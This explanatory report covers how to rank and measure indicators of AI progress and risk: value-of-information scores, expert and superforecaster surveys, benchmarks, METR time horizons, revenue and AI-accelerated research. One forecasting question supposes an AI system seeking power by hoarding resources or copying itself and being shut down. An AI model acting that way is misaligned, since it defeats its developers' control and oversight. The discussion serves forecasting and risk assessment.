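The journal paper is the better indicator, although it would change her estimate much less than the closed programme would. Over a third of the paper's value comes from the case where no such paper appears, since that would lower her estimate to about 6%. The closed programme gives her almost no information unless it happens, and she puts the chance of that at 1%.

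However, the ranking is fragile. If she gave the closure a 2% chance instead of 1%, its score would rise to 8.7% and it would rank first. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so a team should be wary of any high score that depends on a very small probability.

### Other ways to rank the same indicators

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the indicator and the target, and often calculate it as the entropy now minus the average entropy after learning the answer. For the journal paper, this gives 0.469 − (0.30 × 0.722 + 0.70 × 0.316) = 0.031 bits, as before. If the paper appeared, the mathematician would become less certain, because her probability would rise from 10% to 20%, which is closer to an even chance. She would still have learned something, which is one reason to prefer the version with divergences, where every change of belief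 counts as a gain.

A forecaster who writes as Molly recommends mutual information for finding out which considerations matter most to an expert. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), she adds that an indicator must not include the target in its own definition, a rule any team should adopt. For example, "AI produces most new theorems and a journal reports it" would score very well but be useless. The code in her post uses base-10 logarithms, although its notes label the result as bits. This doesn't affect a ranking, but dividing the result by an entropy in bits would give 2.0% for the journal paper instead of 6.7%.

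Other measures can reverse the order. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an event if the target will come true, divided by its probability if the target won't. On the mathematician's numbers, the ratio is 36 for the closed programme and only 2.25 for the journal paper. But it doesn't account for how rarely a university would close such a programme. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) chose VOI over likelihood ratios for this reason in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, their study of why people disagree about extinction risk from AI.

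None of these measures shows whether the answer would change a decision. Decision analysts use "value of information" in a different sense, to mean the expected benefit of choosing with better knowledge. Jackson and Heath's software package *voi* calculates it from a model of the decision. Suppose the funder must decide whether to cut doctoral places, and a wrong choice either way would lose it $10 million. It should then cut them only if the chance of the target is above 50%. The journal paper would never raise the mathematician's estimate that high, so knowing about it is worth nothing to a funder who relies on her. The closure would raise her estimate to 80%, and cutting the places would then reduce the expected loss from $8 million to $2 million. The closure has a 1% chance of happening, so knowing about it is worth 1% of that $6 million reduction, or $60,000.

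| Measure | Journal paper | Closed programme |
|---|---|---|
| VOI, share of the maximum | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Average change in the estimate | 6.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 36 |
| Expected saving for the funder | $0 | $60,000 |

A team that knows which decision its forecasts will inform should work out what probability would change that decision, then check whether each indicator could move the estimate past that threshold. Value of information (VOI) is more useful when many people will use the forecasts for different purposes, or when nobody knows yet which decision they will inform.

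### How the 2024 study rated its questions

McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to rank the 75 questions that came out of their interviews on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute rating each question. In place of AI experts, the team used five colleagues or collaborators who were familiar with the views of worried experts. The team then picked 11 questions for careful rating, mostly high scorers but including two drawn at random from the bottom half. They later added two more, for a total of 13.

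The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, giving the probability of the indicator event and the probability of extinction if that event happened. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, so no question had more than six expert ratings.

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

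The design favoured the interview questions somewhat. Their writers had adjusted thresholds to avoid nearly certain answers, and most of the questions had passed a filter for high VOI, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. But the filter probably gave the 2030 questions little advantage, because the quick ratings hardly predicted the careful ones. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the platforms were not trying to find good indicators. The researchers also adopted the percentage of the maximum as their main measure only after collecting the data.

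The size of the gap also depends on a few extreme answers. The top question for 2030 was about AI systems that cut off many people from their money, voting, travel or other basics. Its average score was 3.6% of the maximum, but one superforecaster's answers gave 25%. That person put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and of the event at 0.5%, and would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. The other seven scores averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Replacing the extreme score with their average would lower the mean for all the 2030 interview questions by about a third, so the gap with the platform questions would shrink but not disappear.

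McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean, arguing that one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable when the purpose is to avoid missing a warning. But the data is too thin for choosing between individual questions, since no difference between any two interview questions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the superforecasters, the most dependable choice may be a question about developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it had sought power, for example by hoarding resources or copying itself. This question never came first on the mean, but it beat its rivals for 2050 and 2070 in 87% of comparisons when the team repeatedly resampled the ratings.

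### What experts and superforecasters found informative

The table gives the average share of the maximum for the questions that scored highest with either group.

| Indicator and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the world's response does not reduce the risk (2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut off many people from money, voting, travel or other basics (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
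| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, while alignment looks very hard and gets little political attention (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
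| An AI system outscores graduate students in a broad test (2040, from a platform) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Both groups thought they would learn from concrete harms. The experts, unlike the superforecasters, also expected to learn a great deal from whether anyone had managed to align a capable AI system. The superforecasters tended to treat the absence of an aligned system by 2070 as mildly good news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI. The experts were also more worried, putting the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The groups differed in too many ways to tell whether expertise, forecasting skill or prior worry explains the contrast in what they expected to learn.

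A team therefore has to decide whose uncertainty it wants to reduce before it ranks questions, and it has to ask those people directly. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins ranked them in roughly the opposite order to the experts, and a question drawn at random from the bottom half came second in the experts' ranking.

The experts found the later questions far more informative, at an average of 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.6% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). This makes sense because people in 2070 will know much more about the risk in 2100 than people in 2030 will. But an organisation that wants early warning can't wait until 2070, so it should rank questions separately for each deadline.

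Even a question that people rate highly can be hard to interpret. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems cut people off from money or voting by 2030 as if they didn't. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked why, since such a shock might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they may have doubted the incident would provoke a useful response. In another of its studies, a similar group of worried participants said an escalating series of deadly or costly incidents would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. If an expert thinks an event would raise and lower the risk equally, it will have no value of information for her, even though it would matter enormously. An interviewer will discover this only by asking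 for her reasons.

High-scoring indicators may also provide overlapping information. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. Their average estimate would fall to about 0.3 times its current level if none of the four events happened, and rise to nearly 11 times that level if all four did. Only an exercise like this can show how much a second indicator adds once the first is known, but it quickly becomes impractical because ten indicators would have 1,024 combinations.

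### Unstable and inconsistent answers

The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart, so McCaslin and colleagues could check whether the answers were consistent. For the 2030 questions, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between a person's quick and careful VOI scores. Every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero in the quick round, but it ranked second in the careful round. The person whose answers gave 25% for the question about people losing access to money and voting had earlier given numbers that implied 1.8%, although the question's wording had not changed.

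Some of the change may reflect better thinking, since people had 20 times as long in the second round. Events in the months between rounds and changes to a few questions may also have contributed. The correlation for the later questions was 0.99, but one question had a single very high rating in both rounds, and for most of the low-scoring questions the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. A one-minute rating might be good enough for discarding hopeless questions, but the revenue question shows that it can also lead people to discard good ones.

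The superforecasters also struggled at first to give consistent numbers. Their answers often implied that extinction and the indicator event were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all. The survey software flagged these contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers, and staff followed up on any that remained. The Forecasting Research Institute's public software for these calculations, *voivod*, has one function for forecasters who give three numbers and another for those who add a fourth, their forecast if the indicator event does not happen. The fourth number allows a fuller check, but it also gives people another way to contradict themselves.

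Molly sees such contradictions as useful. In her example, an expert who starts at 10% works through an indicator and finds that her answers imply 13%. Molly's formula keeps the original 10%, on the view that an indicator that changed the expert's mind must be informative. But suppose the expert starts at 10%, then says that her estimate would be 20% whether or not the event happened. She has learned something from thinking about the question and would learn nothing from the answer, yet the formula gives the event 13.7% of the maximum, twice the score of the journal paper. A team should therefore calculate the score only after the expert has resolved any contradiction.

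### Whether a high score leads to better forecasts

VOI measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what ought to change them. If a panel in the 1970s had believed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion, a question about chess would have had a very high VOI. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the accuracy of conditional forecasts or of forecasts more than about five years ahead. They suggest checking, once the 2030 questions have answers, whether participants change their estimates as they said they would. This would test whether people can predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are right.

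In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested the measure on 293 questions that had already resolved. The questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, so the price of a "yes" contract serves as a probability. Eight language models each proposed one indicator per question, due to resolve within a window of up to 30 days. Dai and colleagues then calculated the divergence between the average price in the 24 hours before each indicator resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

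This approach uses real changes of belief instead of stated ones, but it can't score a single indicator, because the VOI is an average over both possible answers and only one of them occurs. Dai and colleagues show that the average over many questions is still a fair estimate, provided that prices behave like well-informed beliefs, so they score each model rather than each indicator. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Moments picked at random averaged 0.007 bits, because prices also move for other reasons. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than that, and newer models have since replaced all three.

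To test whether high VOI scores were useful, Dai and colleagues gave three other models the indicators and their answers, and asked them to forecast the original questions. With the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's indicators, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight sources of indicators, the correlation between VOI and forecasting accuracy was 0.65. This is encouraging, but there were only eight sources, and market questions that resolve within months are very different from a question about human extinction by 2100. The study did not involve interviews, so it supports VOI as a measure but not the finding that interviews produce better questions.

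GPT-5.4 was the exception among the top models. It had the third-highest VOI, but its indicators barely improved the forecasts. Many of its high-scoring indicators were about public announcements and statements of intent, which moved prices at the time but may have been weaker evidence about the eventual outcome. Indicators of AI progress carry the same risk, because people may give too much weight to a company's announcement of a breakthrough.

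Small differences in wording also had large effects on the scores. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market question was whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Several models proposed the arrest of a suspect as an indicator. When French police arrested two people, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, a divergence of 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 had proposed almost the same indicator but required that a suspect be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and the divergence was 0.002 bits.

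## Choosing measures that track AI progress

After ranking its indicators, a team still has to choose how to measure each one. The research funder could track AI's progress in mathematics by its test scores, the open problems it solves, or how much mathematicians use it. These measures can move very differently. During 2025 and 2026, test scores and solved problems far exceeded most experts' forecasts, while the share of work done with AI's help rose only a little faster than expected.

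### Single benchmarks and their ceilings

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, so it is easy to understand. Developers often publish scores on the day they release a model. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark whose answers a computer can check.

Because a percentage can't go above 100, a successful benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that scores get too close to the ceiling to separate better systems from worse. Murphy and colleagues set the saturation point for FrontierMath at 90% on Tiers 1 to 3, which leave out the hardest problems. Only 23% of their experts gave a central forecast that high for 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. These scores should cover the same tiers, because Todd is on the panel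 and compares them with his own answers to its question. That leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure progress over the four years left in the forecast period.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, panel experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, panel experts | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
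| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, panel experts | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked proof in September 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of that kind, AI researchers in December 2024 | About 2054 | The same proof, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |

The last row comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran and Epoch AI later reviewed. It shows that forecasters can accurately predict a benchmark result one year ahead. The median forecast was also close for two tests of software and research skill, but it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking. The two groups of forecasters differed, so the shorter horizon may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

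The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found for the problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The panel's 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, although many of its members must have expected a much longer wait. A question with a distant deadline can't distinguish an expert who expected the event in 2027 from one who expected it in 2039. Todd also gave a forecast with a near deadline, a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He was doubting the benchmark's validity, meaning whether its score reflects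 the ability people care about, but in this case the score was a better guide than he thought.

Tests with few problems give noisy scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out below the post that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump from 7% to 33% therefore added two problems to those that at least one model had solved. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15.

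A score can also rise because a model has seen the problems during training, which researchers call contamination. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned that popular programming benchmark in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such faults are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a round of reviews Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

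Even with a sound test, the score depends on how the tester runs it. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test on which leading models scored under 1% at its launch in March 2026, according to its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The choice of setup therefore determines which company leads and whether the test is already saturated, so a question about ARC-AGI-3 has to specify the setup in its rules for settling the answer.

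### Combined indices

An index can outlast the benchmarks that go into it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI links them by comparing the results of models that have taken more than one. If models that get 80% on one benchmark get only 20% on another, the second must be harder. A model gets a high index value by doing well on the harder benchmarks.

Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve, which converts an index value into an expected score:

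expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (index value − difficulty)))

The difficulty is the index value at which a model would get half the marks. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Take two invented benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 150:

| Index value | Score with a slope of 0.1 | Score with a slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
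| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.8% |

Raising a score from 10% to 90% takes about 44 index points on the shallow curve and 15 on the steep one. Epoch AI finds that the best index value has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, the rise would take about three years on the shallow curve and about one on the steep curve, which fits Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A team can use this calculation to avoid asking about 2030 scores on a benchmark that will saturate in 2027.

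The curve also shows why Todd was wrong, as he admits, to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial. It represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores went from 2% to 40% in about a year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 69% by the end of September 2026, while extending it along an S-curve gives 90%, much closer to the actual 94%. But the method is sensitive to its starting point. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24% around the time the year began, and an S-curve from there gives only 54%.

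A single combined score hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics. On a version limited to software, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The research funder should use the mathematics version.

A model's value can also change. Lee gives Astra an overall value of 166, but *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 169. The three-point difference equals about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Part of it may come from a new statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced to estimate uncertainty better. The method changed the values of stronger models by about one point on average. It also lets Epoch AI state how sure it is of a ranking.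 For example, it gives a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI can publish values quickly. Its newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record value of 174 two days after Anthropic released the model on 9 November 2026.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Most people can picture a task that takes a programmer three hours, but few know what a score of 174 on an index means. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long tasks take people. Its staff find out how long skilled people take over a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains how they fit an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

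By this measure, GPT-3.5 could do 30-second tasks, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the leading figure from two months earlier.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long, and its 50% horizon is 12 hours. Its 80% horizon would be three hours, because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. Its 99% horizon would be about seven minutes. A forecast about "the METR time horizon" without a percentage could refer to any of these.

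The measure also depends on which tasks METR includes. METR had estimated that horizons double every seven months, or grow by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Its estimates of growth rose sharply when it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that very few of METR's tasks take people more than 16 hours, so the 50% horizon of the best models may be impossible to measure accurately until METR adds more long tasks. The 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer, which makes it the better choice for a team starting now.

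Much office work lacks the clear instructions and definite results of the tasks behind the METR graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common reading of the graph as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce.

### Paid work and expert ratings

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work because it gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients have paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

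Hobbs and colleagues cite a different benchmark from about the same time, consisting of precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations. The best AI system matched or beat human work on it 47.6% of the time. Both tests could reasonably be called measures of whether AI can do professional work. A team that looked at only one would have begun its survey believing either that AI was almost at human level or that it could do hardly anything.

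Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from a company with a product to sell, and judging whole projects takes more effort than checking answers by computer. The index also leaves out physical work and work that requires a long relationship with a client or responsibility for the outcome.

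Fable 5.2 scored only five points (3%) higher than Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units as a thermometer does, so a graph alone can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling. Forecasters can still predict where a line will be on a given date, but it is a mistake to describe the line's slope as the speed of AI progress.

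The OECD uses expert ratings for abilities that have no good test. Its capability indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including social interaction, creativity, critical thinking and physical manipulation. They cover far more of what people do than any benchmark, and a minister can understand them. But with only five levels, a system can improve a great deal without changing its rating. The ratings also appear late, so the scenarios paper of February 2026 used ones that describe AI in late 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was still around 2%. A team could avoid the delay by asking its own panel to rate AI on the same scale every six months, but the ratings would still miss improvements within a level.

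### Computing power and investment

Developers need chips and money before they can train a model, so measures of these inputs may give early notice of progress. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. Epoch AI publishes such estimates within a few months, mostly by inferring them from chip sales and similar records.

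Estimates of growth in AI capacity depend heavily on how capacity is measured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the total electrical capacity of the world's largest data centres, and the median expert expected it to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or 2.6 times in six years. Epoch AI finds roughly that much growth in one year in the computing ability of newly installed AI chips. The two figures are compatible because the first includes data centres that do no AI work, while the second also reflects chips getting more done per watt with each generation. Even computing ability is an imperfect measure, since Epoch AI finds that chips can improve much more at running models than in raw speed.

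Investment figures have wider gaps. The panel's median expert expected private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Murphy and colleagues took the series from Our World in Data, which warns that it covers only certain private deals. The series may leave out spending by publicly traded companies, government funding, data centres and research inside firms. Much of the AI boom falls into those categories, so the series could stay flat while total spending rose sharply. The original source doesn't fully disclose its method, so it is hard to know what a forecast of $260 billion refers to.

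### Revenue and adoption

Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, and it has no upper limit. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's growth does.

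News reports usually give annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a year. In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's at $70 billion. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion. The lower figure reflected a different way of counting sales, not a change in the business, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily log of AI news, filed the story under the gap between commercial hype and actual revenue.

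The accounting choice determines which company has more revenue. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion that September. On that figure, Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI if each company used its own method, and slightly behind if both counted partner sales in full.

Surveys of use have a different weakness, because their uncertainty can be as large as the change they are meant to measure. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues cite a revised estimate for November 2024 of 1.6% to 6.6%, so the 2025 figure falls within the previous year's range. Some other measures of use show a clearer change. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. A team should ask about frequency or hours, because "uses AI" covers both a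 person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and one who uses it for half of her job.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do much of the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next. Many forecasters therefore care more about how much of this research AI systems can do than about any other measure, but a few companies hold most of the evidence.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A small team examined results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

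The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its values can't be compared directly with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the group's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress on this index has become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

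An outsider can't settle which of these is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders usually get less than this, but they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

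Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The continuing acceleration becomes visible once METR adds the unreleased models.

Anthropic's public statements were also a poor substitute. Its public risk report in August described the boost from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its figures. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which gives the company a reason to choose a measure that keeps it below that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the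 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

"Speed-up" can also refer to several quantities, and their values differ by a factor of more than eight.

| What has sped up at Anthropic | Factor | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in capabilities, comparing all developers' models | 1.4 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |
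| Progress in capabilities, comparing Anthropic's models | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |
| A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 | Economic models by Thomas Kwa of METR |
| Code merged per day, against 2021–2024 | 8 | Anthropic's count |
| Researchers' labour, as METR's estimate would require | About 10 | Calculation by Ajeya Cotra of METR |
| Researchers' labour, as staff describe it | About 12 | Informal reports by employees |

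*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the factor for labour should be so much larger than the factor for progress. AI improves through better methods and more computing power, and faster research speeds up only the methods. Suppose methods used to provide 60% of progress and computing power 40%. To double the rate of progress while computing power grows as before, methods have to provide 160% of the old total, so they have to improve 2.7 times as fast.

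Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so with no extra experiments, labour has to grow by a factor of 2.7 squared, or about seven. She raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. METR's estimate of 2 and the staff's estimate of 12 could therefore both be right. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence, and a different split between labour and experiments would change her answer considerably.

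Counts of code are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026) uses the eightfold rise in merged code to infer that researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. *The Wire* summarises a study, covered by the news site Ars Technica, in which AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

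Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic relied on one in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) judged that it provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. METR's earlier research also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the wording of such surveys and how long people spent answering them.

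Despite these problems, METR's estimate changed forecasts. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, and name METR's report as the biggest single reason. The estimate therefore had a very high value of information. But a panel that wants to forecast the measure has no regular series to follow, because METR has assessed only one company, once, with that company's permission.

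### Whether the choice of measure changes who looks accurate

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The results are more mixed when his evidence is sorted by measure.

| Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
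|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, median expert 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Far too low |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | Most too low, Todd on track |
| Work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% | Slightly too low |
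| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |
| Revenue of all leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd $225 billion | Not yet known | Possibly too high |
| Economic growth and employment | Most people expected no large effect yet | No large effect so far | About right |

On the two benchmarks, forecasters look better the more progress they predicted. On revenue, the superforecasters' predictions were too low and Todd's may prove too high. Growth and employment don't separate the groups. A scorecard made up mostly of benchmarks will favour optimists, while one about the wider economy would have made cautious forecasters look just as good.

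The superforecasters' figure of $90 billion was too low whichever way revenue is counted. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion to OpenAI's revenue in September gives $115 billion by one method and $135 billion by the other, with three months still to go.

An older analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a sharper contrast between measures. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

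The choice of measure affects company leaders' forecasting record more than any other group's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five bold public predictions by August 2026, several of them by company leaders, as one hit and four misses. The hit was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were predictions that AI would replace radiologists, write 90% of code, join the workforce and become smarter than any human. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the anonymous site chooses the loudest ones. It also counts predictions that come true late as misses, whereas Todd says that things the leaders promised within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Even so, the one hit was on a contest with marked answers, and most of the misses were about AI's effect on work.

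Todd is also one of the forecasters he grades, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. His main finding holds if the measures change, because nearly every forecast of a quickly changing measure was too low. His ranking of the groups depends more on which measures are used. A team trying to identify its best forecasters should score them separately on capabilities, revenue and economic effects before combining the results.

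### Choosing among the families

A panel that forecasts several years ahead will usually need one measure of capability that AI systems are unlikely to max out in that time, and one measure of how much AI is used in the economy. Single benchmarks are better for questions about the next year or so, and a panel that repeats its survey will have to replace them when they no longer track progress.

| Family | Best suited to | Main weakness | Publisher and delay |
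|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | A specific skill, up to about a year ahead | Saturates quickly, and the setup changes the score | Developers and testers, often on release day |
| Combined index | General capability over several years | Hides differences between fields, and past values change | Epoch AI, within days of a major release |
| Length of task | Explaining progress in software to non-specialists | Too few long tasks, and the required success rate changes the result | METR, once it has tested a model |
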